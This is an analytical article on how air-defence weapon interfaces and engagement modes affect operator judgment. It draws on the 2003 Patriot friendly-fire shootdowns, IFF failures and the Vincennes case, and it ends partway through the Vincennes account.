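# Designing weapon interfaces and controls that preserve operator judgment

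## What a weapon interface does and what operators decide through it

An engagement interface is the set of displays, controls and prompts through which an operator starts, supervises or stops a weapon's attack. The operator may sit in the cabin of an air defence battery, in a warship's operations room or at a drone station far from the target. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses an international design standard's definition of an interface as all the parts of a system that give the user information and controls for a task. The target is usually out of sight, so the operator judges it from what the screen shows and can act on it only through the buttons, menus and radio links that the designer supplied.

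US doctrine divides an attack into six steps, according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) sorts a warship's equipment into parts that detect, parts that control and parts that engage. A finer division is more useful for studying interfaces because it separates the moments when an operator can still change the outcome: detect, track, classify, identify, authorise, release, guide, strike and assess.

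### An unknown aircraft, from detection to aftermath

Suppose a missile crew guards an airfield. Its radar picks up an unexpected aircraft 90 kilometres away, flying straight towards the airfield at 250 metres a second. It will arrive in six minutes. It may be an attacker, an allied jet with a dead radio or an airliner off its route.

When the system detects a contact, a new symbol appears on the screen, perhaps with an alert. The crew can do little yet except direct more radar effort at the contact, which may not be real. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of MIT student slides on the US Army's Patriot air defence system, Bertuccelli (2004) describes "ghosting", in which false targets appeared on crews' displays, and adds that the crews' simulators did not train them for it.

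The system next builds a track, its record of one detected object. Bath defines a track as everything the combat system knows about that object: its position, velocity, type and, where applicable, whose it is. Captioned photographs of an older missile system's consoles, in BMPG's *Andy McReady*, show a track displayed as a marker with the target's course and predicted position at interception, beside a block of figures for bearing, range, height and speed. Software estimates these figures from many radar readings rather than measuring them directly. Smoothing the readings more heavily makes the estimates steadier but less accurate when an aircraft turns. Data from other ships and aircraft arrives with its own delays and gaps. To tell whether an aircraft is descending, a crew therefore needs its recent history as well as its current height, and Patriot crews could call up such a history.

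Classification settles what kind of object the track represents: an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile, a piece of debris. Identification settles whose it is. For identity, the combat systems that Bath describes apply stored rules, called doctrine, which specify what further evidence the system needs before it treats a target as identified. Some of that evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly equipment answers automatically. On the Patriot console of Bertuccelli's slides the result reached the crew as a colour: green for friendly, amber for unknown, red for hostile. (Patriot's makers have since introduced a colour touch-screen console, Army Technology reported.)

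The aircraft in the example stays amber. The crew can repeat the query, ask the crew of a radar plane what they see, or compare the track with known flight routes. They are trying to reach positive identification, the degree of certainty about a target that the rules require before an attack. An identification aid, a device or program that indicates whether the target is probably friendly or hostile, may help them.

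The operator's role in authorising fire depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Patriot has both modes. The crew, screen and aircraft may be the same in each, but hesitating prevents the system from firing in semi-automatic mode and lets it shoot the aircraft down in automatic mode. Designers sometimes add friction at this point, meaning a step or delay intended to make the operator think before the weapon fires.

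To release the missile, the system selects a launcher, loads the target data and ignites the motor. Bertuccelli's slides estimate roughly 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for checking and identifying the target, and 20 for preparing the launcher. The unknown aircraft flies between 12.5 and 25 kilometres in the 50 to 100 seconds this takes. The most important display feature during this time is a clear indication of launcher status, so that the crew knows whether the next command will prepare a missile or fire it.

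Bath explains that after launch a missile may steer itself, receive updated target data by radio, or receive direct steering commands. Its own sensor then finds the target and homes on it. An operator who learns at this stage that the target is an airliner can save it only if a link still reaches the missile and the missile can respond to an abort command. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot system, includes an in-flight abort in its chart of the crew's decisions.

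Crews rely on indirect signs on the display to assess a shot and decide whether to fire again. In the BMPG photographs, a warhead burst appears as ghostly noise across the display, and a target that is breaking up appears as a spike that widens and slows. These signs don't show whose aircraft was hit, so a hit on the wrong target looks like a success.

### Supervising a machine that does most of the work

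Many current systems carry out most of these steps themselves. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which the machine performs the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work on spaceflight, where radio delay made it hard to steer a craft from the ground and some of the control had to move on board. In air defence, the speed and number of threats created the pressure to automate. Automatic mode is a form of supervisory control. Semi-automatic mode keeps the person "in the loop", making the main decisions. Researchers have also drawn up scales with many levels between manual and automatic.

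A supervisor needs situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. In the example, the crew perceives an aircraft at a certain height and speed. They understand that it has not answered the IFF query and is outside the usual air routes. They project that it will be close enough to bomb the airfield in about four minutes. A display of raw positions supports only the first level, so the crew must work out the other two under pressure.

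People are poor at sustained monitoring. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance studies in which even highly motivated operators struggled to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening. They also describe automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs, which makes operators less attentive to evidence that contradicts the machine. Puscas reports a related problem that Endsley named the automation conundrum, in which more reliable automation makes its overseer less likely to notice a failure and take over. A crew can miss a failure without being lazy, because a thousand correct labels give it good reason to believe the next one and it has no cue that this one rests on weak evidence.

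Two kinds of error are possible at the moment of decision. A false alarm treats a harmless or friendly object as hostile; a miss fails to treat a hostile object as hostile. If *p* is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, firing has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Bertuccelli estimated that failing to fire at a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly military aircraft could kill fewer than ten. With 1,000 deaths against 10, the threshold for firing is about a 1% chance that the target is hostile, and a crew that accepted those figures would fire at nearly anything. If the unknown aircraft might instead carry 200 passengers, and a real attacker would kill 20 people, the threshold rises to 91%. Crews don't do this calculation at the console, and rules of engagement settle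 much of it beforehand. Bertuccelli also doubted that the theory described Patriot crews well, because they seemed neither to change their threshold nor to lose trust when false targets appeared. The arithmetic still shows why one fixed alarm setting cannot suit both a missile raid and a sky with airliners in it, and why an operator who reads a red symbol as certainty may fire on that basis alone.

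### What preserving judgment demands of a design

The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that a person needs situation awareness, enough time to intervene and a means of intervening to supervise an autonomous system effectively. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) find similar elements in existing definitions of "meaningful human control", the dominant phrase in the diplomatic debate, along with testing and accountability, which lie mostly outside the interface. An engagement interface must give the operator enough correct information, enough time, a real alternative to firing and a control that works. The alternative is easy to overlook because an operator can have the other three and still face a prompt to which yes is the only sensible answer.

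A design can fail on every one of these even with a person at the console. Hawley complains that US officials and developers declare the rule of "positive human control" satisfied even when it means little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems, examined four that had shot down the wrong aircraft, and concluded that automation had left operators with roles that were both minimal and impossibly complex. Because they chose the four for their failures, the study cannot show how often supervision succeeds, but it does establish that an operator's presence is weak evidence of control.

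A screen can look complete while the information on it is wrong. Bath reproduces the US armed services' measures of an air picture, which count identification as *complete* when no tracked object remains "unknown" and as *accurate* when every label is correct. A system that turned every amber symbol red or green would score perfectly on the first measure and could do badly on the second. The crew watching the unknown aircraft would then see a red symbol, with no sign that the aircraft had not replied to the query or that its height was uncertain. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns emergency response rather than weapons, recommends displaying conflicting data and the limits of a model's confidence instead of reducing them to a single colour code. Showing more data does not solve the problem by itself, since Puscas lists overload among the things that make supervision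 fail. Simplifying the screen does not solve it either, because many specialists she cites think this merely hides the complexity.

The countdown on the display can overstate how much time the crew has to decide. If automatic mode gives them 20 seconds to veto a launch after three hours of watching an empty sky, they will spend much of that time working out what is happening. The Red Cross report notes that air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems. It suggests a safeguard that always alerts the operator and leaves enough time to intervene before an attack begins.

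Whether holding fire is a real alternative depends partly on what the crew can do instead, such as query again or ask a fighter to take a look, and partly on what waiting costs. Bath gives a simplified formula for a defence with several layers, each of which gets a shot at every attacker. If each layer stops an attacker with probability *K*, there are *L* layers and *N* attackers, the chance of stopping them all is

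[1 − (1 − *K*)^*L*]^*N*.

If *K* is 0.7, a crew that waits and loses one of three layers sees its chance of stopping a single aircraft fall from 97% to 91%. Against five attackers, the same wait lowers the chance of stopping them all from 87% to 62%. The formula assumes that the layers succeed or fail independently, which is only approximately true of real defences. Even so, waiting reduces the chance of success much less against one unknown aircraft than against a raid. An interface that shows how long the crew can wait before losing a layer gives them a reason to use that time, while one that offers only "confirm" does not.

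Finally, a weapon can have a stop control that does not work when needed. The enemy may be jamming the link that carries the command, the command may come too late for the missile to receive it, or the control may be three menus deep. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that menu-based screens in civilian products weaken the connection between a person's actions and the system's state. It proposes powered switches and knobs that both set and show that state, but this is a design concept without evidence from weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also calls for simple emergency controls and prompt notice of any change of state. Even when a control is easy to use, stopping a system abruptly can be more dangerous than waiting, as the Red Cross report observes, and a person who takes over without knowing the situation may make it worse.

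The four demands also conflict with speed, and some specialists think speed should take priority. Hepworth and colleagues object that constant human control gives up the advantage of fast machines and depends on links that an adversary will attack. They would have a commander set the intent and limits beforehand and let the machine act within them. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that people making each decision could not cope with a mass missile attack. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement that human judgment can take various forms, including judgment exercised before deployment. That may be adequate against missiles over open sea, but it leaves a gap in the case of the unknown aircraft, because a commander who approved a firing zone in the morning judged a class of targets without seeing this one. If an airliner strays into the zone, the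 operator at the console is best placed to notice, using whatever the interface provides.

The first sources of evidence on how well interfaces serve operators are accident inquiries and weapons' service records, which cover real weapons and real deaths but mostly cases that went wrong. Laboratory experiments isolate a single feature, such as a confidence display, usually in conditions unlike combat. Designers also use methods that start from the operator's task to work out what a display should contain. Military standards and directives set out what designers must do, and trials with trained crews under stress come closest to testing whether meeting those requirements helps operators.

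## Engagement modes in air defence: the Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days. The first accident, over Kuwait, killed the two crew members of a British Tornado. The second, over Iraq, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Both times the operators believed they faced an enemy missile. The second accident is also an example of mode confusion, in which an operator acts on a wrong belief about which mode the system is in or what that mode will do.

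### Where the two modes came from

Patriot's semi-automatic mode grew out of an older Army missile system, the Hawk, and gives the crew slightly more computer help than the Hawk did. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a Safeguard crew gave the go-ahead, the computer mostly ran the battle by itself. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a nuclear war. Patriot, however, works at lower altitudes, where allied jets and enemy missiles share a crowded sky and the software has many more chances to misidentify something.

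Hawley calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", moments when the crew can influence an engagement already under way. In semi-automatic mode, the crew can query the track again or call headquarters while the system waits for authorisation. In automatic mode, which has no such pause, the crew can still call off a shot but can do little to steer the logic, for example by making the system hold fire on one doubtful track while it deals with the others. Hawley also calls the logic brittle, because it sorts tracks by fixed criteria and handles ambiguous ones poorly.

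The batteries involved in the 2003 F/A-18 accident were in an automatic mode limited to ballistic missiles. That limit protects aircraft only if the software can distinguish aircraft from missiles.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. The Army judged the results a triumph and became less cautious. By 2002 its guidance made automatic the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). Patriot's results against ballistic missiles in 2003 lend that choice some support. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended.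 It counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

### The Tornado: a person approved the wrong label

Late on 22 March 2003 the Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home on a radar's own emissions. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, the rules allowed the crew to defend themselves, and they fired.

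The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The programmers had based them on the many such missiles available around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. One criterion was the absence of an IFF reply, so when the Patriot crew queried the aircraft and got no answer, this could look like new evidence even though the classification already relied on it. The missing reply was also weak evidence of a threat. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The equipment could also have replied in a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it.

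The battery also lacked other information. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning cut off from headquarters rather than in automatic mode. It thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

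Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. Neither states when the decision time began, and the two figures may measure different intervals. The inquiry also found that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved the Tornado, but it looked dangerous to soldiers who believed a missile was heading for their radar. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

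A person probably approved this shot. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a user confirmed an engagement of a wrongly identified track, which fits the inquiry's statement that the crew launched the missile. If so, the safer mode worked as designed but did not prevent the shot, and a clearer mode indicator would not have helped, since nobody was confused about the mode. A more useful display would have shown the basis for the identification: a matching flight path, no encrypted reply, and no codes loaded for the other kind of query.

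### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could select a target but could not fire at it.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made everyone more confident in the others. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two radars of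 the same type with similar software can make the same mistake.

The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at the command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher engaged the track. The table shows what each combination of settings does when the system already holds a track that meets its firing criteria.

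| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | Nothing fires. The crew must ready a launcher and then authorise the shot. | Nothing fires until an operator authorises the shot. |
| **Automatic mode** | Nothing fires, but only because no launcher is ready. | The system fires unless an operator stops it. |

The same logic fits in one line. Let *T* stand for a track that meets the firing criteria, *R* for launchers at ready, *A* for automatic mode, *C* for an operator's consent and *S* for an operator's command to stop. Patriot launches when this is true:

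*T* and *R* and (*A* or *C*) and not *S*.

Just before the order, *T* and *A* were already true and nobody had given a command to stop. The order supplied the only missing condition, *R*. Because the battery was in automatic mode, those five words moved it into the one cell of the table where the system fires by itself. In semi-automatic mode, they would have moved it one cell to the right in the top row, and it would still have needed consent to fire. The crew had almost no time to stop the engagement because the track was already present when the launchers became ready. They would have had at least a short interval if the launchers had been ready before the track appeared.

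According to Hawley, the director may not have known the batteries were in automatic mode, or may have forgotten in the rush that readying a launcher in that mode would fire it. Both are mode confusion, but they call for different displays. The standby practice made either mistake easier because a battery with its launchers on standby behaves the same way in both modes, as the left-hand column of the table shows. Nothing that happened under that practice would have reminded anyone which mode was on.

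The official wording is easy to misread. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two interceptors were launched. The Washington Post reported this as an order to launch two missiles.

Accounts differ on what produced the radar track. Central Command says the batteries mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and believes no object was there. In his account, the interceptor flew to the predicted spot, switched on its seeker to look for a ballistic missile, and found the F/A-18 nearby. Better identification of the track might have saved the pilot if Central Command is right. But if Hawley is right, the crew had no aircraft on that track to identify, and the useful safeguards would have been a warning of interference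 and a firm hold on launching.

### Remedies in the controls

The first remedy is to show the current mode to the officer giving the orders. In the accident, the batteries were in automatic mode, but the order came from the battalion. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a command centre that coordinates several batteries and has only a limited ability to control them remotely. An officer there would not see a mode light in a battery's cabin. The centre's display needs to show each battery's mode next to its launcher status, because the danger comes from the combination of the two.

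Displaying the mode helps a director who does not know it, but a director who knows the mode may still forget its effect. The system should therefore state the consequence of a command before accepting it, such as "Launcher 3 will fire at track 27 immediately". This prompt needs to appear only when a target is waiting and automatic mode is on, so that crews don't get used to dismissing it during routine changes of readiness. If the director gives the order by voice, the prompt must reach the soldier who carries it out, so that the soldier has a reason to ask what the director meant.

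A third remedy changes the logic, by making sure that no command about readiness can also grant authority to fire. The Army did roughly this. In the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley described a new control called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. In the notation above, Weapon Safe removes *A*, so the system launches only on

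*T* and *R* and *C* and not *S*.

Hawley wrote that this had the same effect as putting launchers on standby "but without the downside", but he did not say what the downside was. One downside is that taking launchers off standby can restore automatic fire, as it did in the F/A-18 accident. Another is probably delay, because a launcher on standby needs time to become ready. Of the three remedies, this one looks strongest for the F/A-18 case because it works even when the director is wrong about the mode. In a heavy missile raid, however, someone would have to consent to every shot. It also would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew consented to that shot.

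The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion from the wider record. It judged Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, and called for "more operator involvement and control". In extracts from its classified report, which Hawley reproduces, the board recommends moving towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The board also wanted the military to repair the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in exercises for years, and to give batteries a better shared air picture. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without adding much time. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, hoped the accidents would not lead to changes that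 slowed future operations.

Hawley's 2007 report describes Army plans for a fire coordination centre in each battalion, on the reasoning that two people in a van could no longer run engagements by themselves. However, a later software test produced errors much like those of 2003. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had added oversight of firing decisions and training in how to question the system's labels. After the second accident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and it still held that authority in 2017.

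Modes remained a concern for crews. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission. "Insufficient mode awareness" came fifth, with a mean score of 4.3 out of 8. Some soldiers dismissed it because training covered it, while others ranked it high because it could lead to friendly fire. They described crews who switched off or ignored alerts. An operator might also change a setting and then fail to return to the correct mode. The top-ranked problem, at 6.9, was an incomplete understanding of how the system works, defined to include not knowing how an operator's actions affect it. The tactical director's error would fit under either heading, so the middling rank for mode awareness is weak evidence that the problem is minor. All of these accounts date from 2019 or earlier, so they do not establish how Patriot's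 controls handle consent in 2026.

### Automatic fire on Aegis ships

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job at sea, and its crews can also let it fire by itself. It divides the automation into more parts than Patriot does. Kahn and colleagues list stored doctrines that a crew can switch on singly or together. One sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes tracks that look like clutter. Two others, Auto SM and Auto-Special, correspond to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

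Hawley attributes much of Patriot's trouble to the lack of such intermediate points of control. Kahn and colleagues consider Patriot and the Navy's Aegis very similar in function and attribute the difference to the organisations that use them. Army guidance favoured automatic mode and Army training drilled routines, whereas the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track and taught them that the equipment fails. The Tornado shootdown supports this view, because a crew trained to trust the system's label approved the engagement in what was probably semi-automatic mode. The F/A-18 shootdown fits Hawley's explanation better, since an additional consent step would have held the missile whatever the crew's attitude. The Navy's approach also did not prevent the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

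### Two errors in eleven engagements, or in 41,000 flights

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley cites the resulting share, 18%, as the unacceptable rate that prompted the Army to request his study. The figure is very imprecise because there were only 11 cases. If the engagements were independent and had the same chance of error, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. However, they were not independent, since the crews shared training and software, and procedures changed between the two accidents.

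The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If there had been 90 instead of nine, the same two errors would have made up 2% of engagements, and three people would still have died. The number of friendly flights, which the Defense Science Board puts at 41,000, is a better denominator for the risk to aircrew. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but with so few events, the 95% interval runs from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 6,000.

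The Defense Science Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If every unit had seen all 41,000 flights, the total would be 2.46 million at most. An error rate of one in a million would then produce two or three wrong engagements. A system can therefore be extremely reliable on each observation and still shoot down friendly aircraft in a month of war.

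How far a crew should trust a missile symbol also depends on these numbers. With nine real missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, software that mislabelled just one flight in 4,600 would produce about nine false missiles, so the symbol would be right only half the time. Crews trained to trust the software had no way of knowing this, because the screen showed the same symbol however many friendly aircraft were flying.

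### The dispute over blame

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It held that the evidence available at the time justified terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning what happened. He argues that the crews did what their training and commanders had taught them, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

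The argument depends on how much time the director had and what the screens showed. According to NBC News Clone, the pilot's father said Navy officials had told him that the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to notice an unintended launch, work out that the track was false and get an abort command to the missiles. The short time favours Hawley, but the board saw classified evidence, and the public accounts do not disclose which signs it thought the director should have caught. Hawley's defence of the crews is also incomplete, because Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing a battery to launch status, though it did not explain how. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that Central Command eventually decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

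Other accounts trace the accidents to causes further from the console. A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's findings confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may be true, but the design may have been wrong for the conditions. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes an earlier Patriot failure to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors, and includes the 2003 shootdowns among the cases for its theory. Hawley agrees that the accidents resulted from decisions made years before, but is more pessimistic about preventing them. He regards such accidents as "normal", meaning that a system this complex will sometimes fail through combinations of events nobody foresaw.

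### How far accident inquiries can be trusted

The inquiries are good evidence that a particular failure can happen. The loss of one F/A-18 proves that a readiness order could cause a missile launch, however many other interceptions succeeded. The inquiries are much weaker evidence of which cause mattered most. The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors in the Tornado accident, from the missile criteria to airspace routing, but does not weight them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command, investigating the same accident, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF and found no negligence by the battery. Both accounts can be accurate, but a designer who read only the second would repair the aircraft's equipment without changing the console.

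Secrecy makes the causes harder to check. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its summary of the F/A-18 inquiry, and the summary does not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a missile. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary says there was often too little data to determine exact causes. Much of the detail about the readiness order comes from Hawley, who was informed but not neutral, since he had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode.

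The largest gap in the record is the lack of a count of near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, which the Army did not act on. Two days after the Tornado accident, a US F-16 pilot who believed that a Patriot radar had targeted his aircraft fired a missile at the battery, and the encounter was recorded because he fired. Investigators sometimes document a near miss when it accompanies an accident. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, they did so after the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet. But there is usually no inquiry when a crew doubts a symbol, waits ten seconds and sees that it is an airliner. The 2003 reports do not show how often, before the day it failed, the standby practice gave a Patriot crew the second look that its commanders wanted.

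## Identifying friend and foe: what accident inquiries found

In both Patriot accidents of 2003, crews trusted an incorrect label. Air defence crews have five main safeguards against such errors: the IFF query, shared position data, checks of the flight profile, visual identification, and software that refuses to fire at a confirmed friend. All five can fail without any warning on the screen, and a friendly aircraft then looks much like an enemy one. Two US cruisers, the *Vincennes* in 1988 and the *Gettysburg* in 2024, shot down aircraft after several of these safeguards failed at once.

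### Five safeguards and their silent failures

An aircraft's transponder, the device that answers an IFF query, can reply in several modes. Mode II replies are military, Mode III serves airliners as well as military aircraft, and Modes 4 and 5 use encryption so that only friendly equipment can answer. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but such systems identify only friends, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress. An enemy gives no reply, but neither does a friend whose transponder has failed, as the Tornado's did in 2003. A fault in the ship's own software can also lose the replies of every friendly aircraft. In each case the operator sees a track marked "unknown".

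Aircraft on Link 16, a data network that connects ships and fighter jets, automatically transmit their position and identity without being queried. The ship's computer matches each message to a radar track. If the aircraft stops transmitting, or the computer delays the message, the radar track stays on the screen without its friendly label.

A flight-profile check compares a track's height, speed, course and timing with those expected of an airliner or a returning friendly jet. It goes wrong when the expected profile is out of date, for instance because an airliner left late or commanders changed the plan for bringing jets home. The operator then sees correct track data, but the aircraft appears to be breaking a rule that no longer applies.

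Visual identification usually requires a fighter to fly close enough to look, and even then different aircraft can look alike. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a trade journal's warning that the Soviet Su-27 looks like the US Navy's F-14 from ahead or behind. In 1994 two US F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi gunships and shot them down, killing 26 people. According to GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, the F-15s' role was to enter the area first and check it for hostile aircraft, so the pilots probably did not expect to find friendly aircraft there. Nothing alerts a pilot to this kind of mistake, because misidentifying an aircraft feels the same as identifying it correctly.

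The last safeguard is in the firing software. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before any missile shot, the ship's system automatically queries the target and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. This check depends on the same reply as the ordinary IFF query, so one fault can defeat both. When no reply arrives, the software permits the shot. The operator sees a normal launch sequence and may take it as further confirmation that the target is not a friend.

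### What a missing reply is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly. Let *f* be the share of approaching aircraft that are friendly, and *m* the chance that a friend's reply fails to reach the operator's screen. If enemies never reply, then

P(friendly, given no reply) = *f* × *m* / (*f* × *m* + 1 − *f*).

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 approaching aircraft are friendly. If the equipment is working and misses 2% of friendly aircraft, 18 friendly and 100 enemy aircraft give no reply, so an aircraft that doesn't reply has a 15% chance of being friendly. If a fault makes the equipment miss half of all friendly aircraft, 450 friendly and 100 enemy aircraft give no reply, and the chance rises to 82%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *f*. All the numbers are illustrative.

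| Share of aircraft that are friendly | IFF working (misses 2%) | IFF degraded (misses 50%) | IFF dead (misses all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 15% | 82% | 90% |
| **50%** | 2% | 33% | 50% |
| **5%** | 0.1% | 3% | 5% |

A crew that would fire on any track more likely hostile than friendly should fire in the first cell of the table's top row and hold fire in the second, even though the track looks identical in both. This is a reason to show equipment health beside the track, where the person deciding will see it, and not only on a maintenance panel across the room. A useful label might read "No reply; IFF currently missing half of known friends". The system could estimate that figure from the share of aircraft already confirmed as friendly, by voice or by Link 16, that are failing to answer.

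Besides knowing the state of the equipment, a crew needs a count of the friendly aircraft still in the air. In the bottom row, a crew that believes almost no friends are airborne will think a silent aircraft hostile even if it knows that the IFF is not working. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that where the United States dominates the sky, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so a missing reply would probably not justify firing.

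A second missing identification signal may add less evidence than it seems to. If IFF and Link 16 each miss 2% of friends and fail independently, both will miss the same friend only once in 2,500 cases. But if a single software fault blocks both, the missing Link 16 message adds no evidence beyond the missing IFF reply.

### *Vincennes*: the data and the crew's reports

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had recorded data that investigators could compare with the crew's reports. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes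 two large differences between them, in the aircraft's identity and its altitude.

Aegis recorded only Mode III IFF replies from the airliner. But the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II code on a separate IFF readout, and intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters. The readout picked up replies only from a chosen range, which the operator had to change by hand to follow a moving aircraft. The sailor had selected the airliner at take-off and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the readout was still collecting replies from around Bandar Abbas. The inquiry concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

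The sailor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. The tag did not show that it was based on one momentary reply. A third crew member queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but the tag stayed. Someone told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. A sailor had also checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

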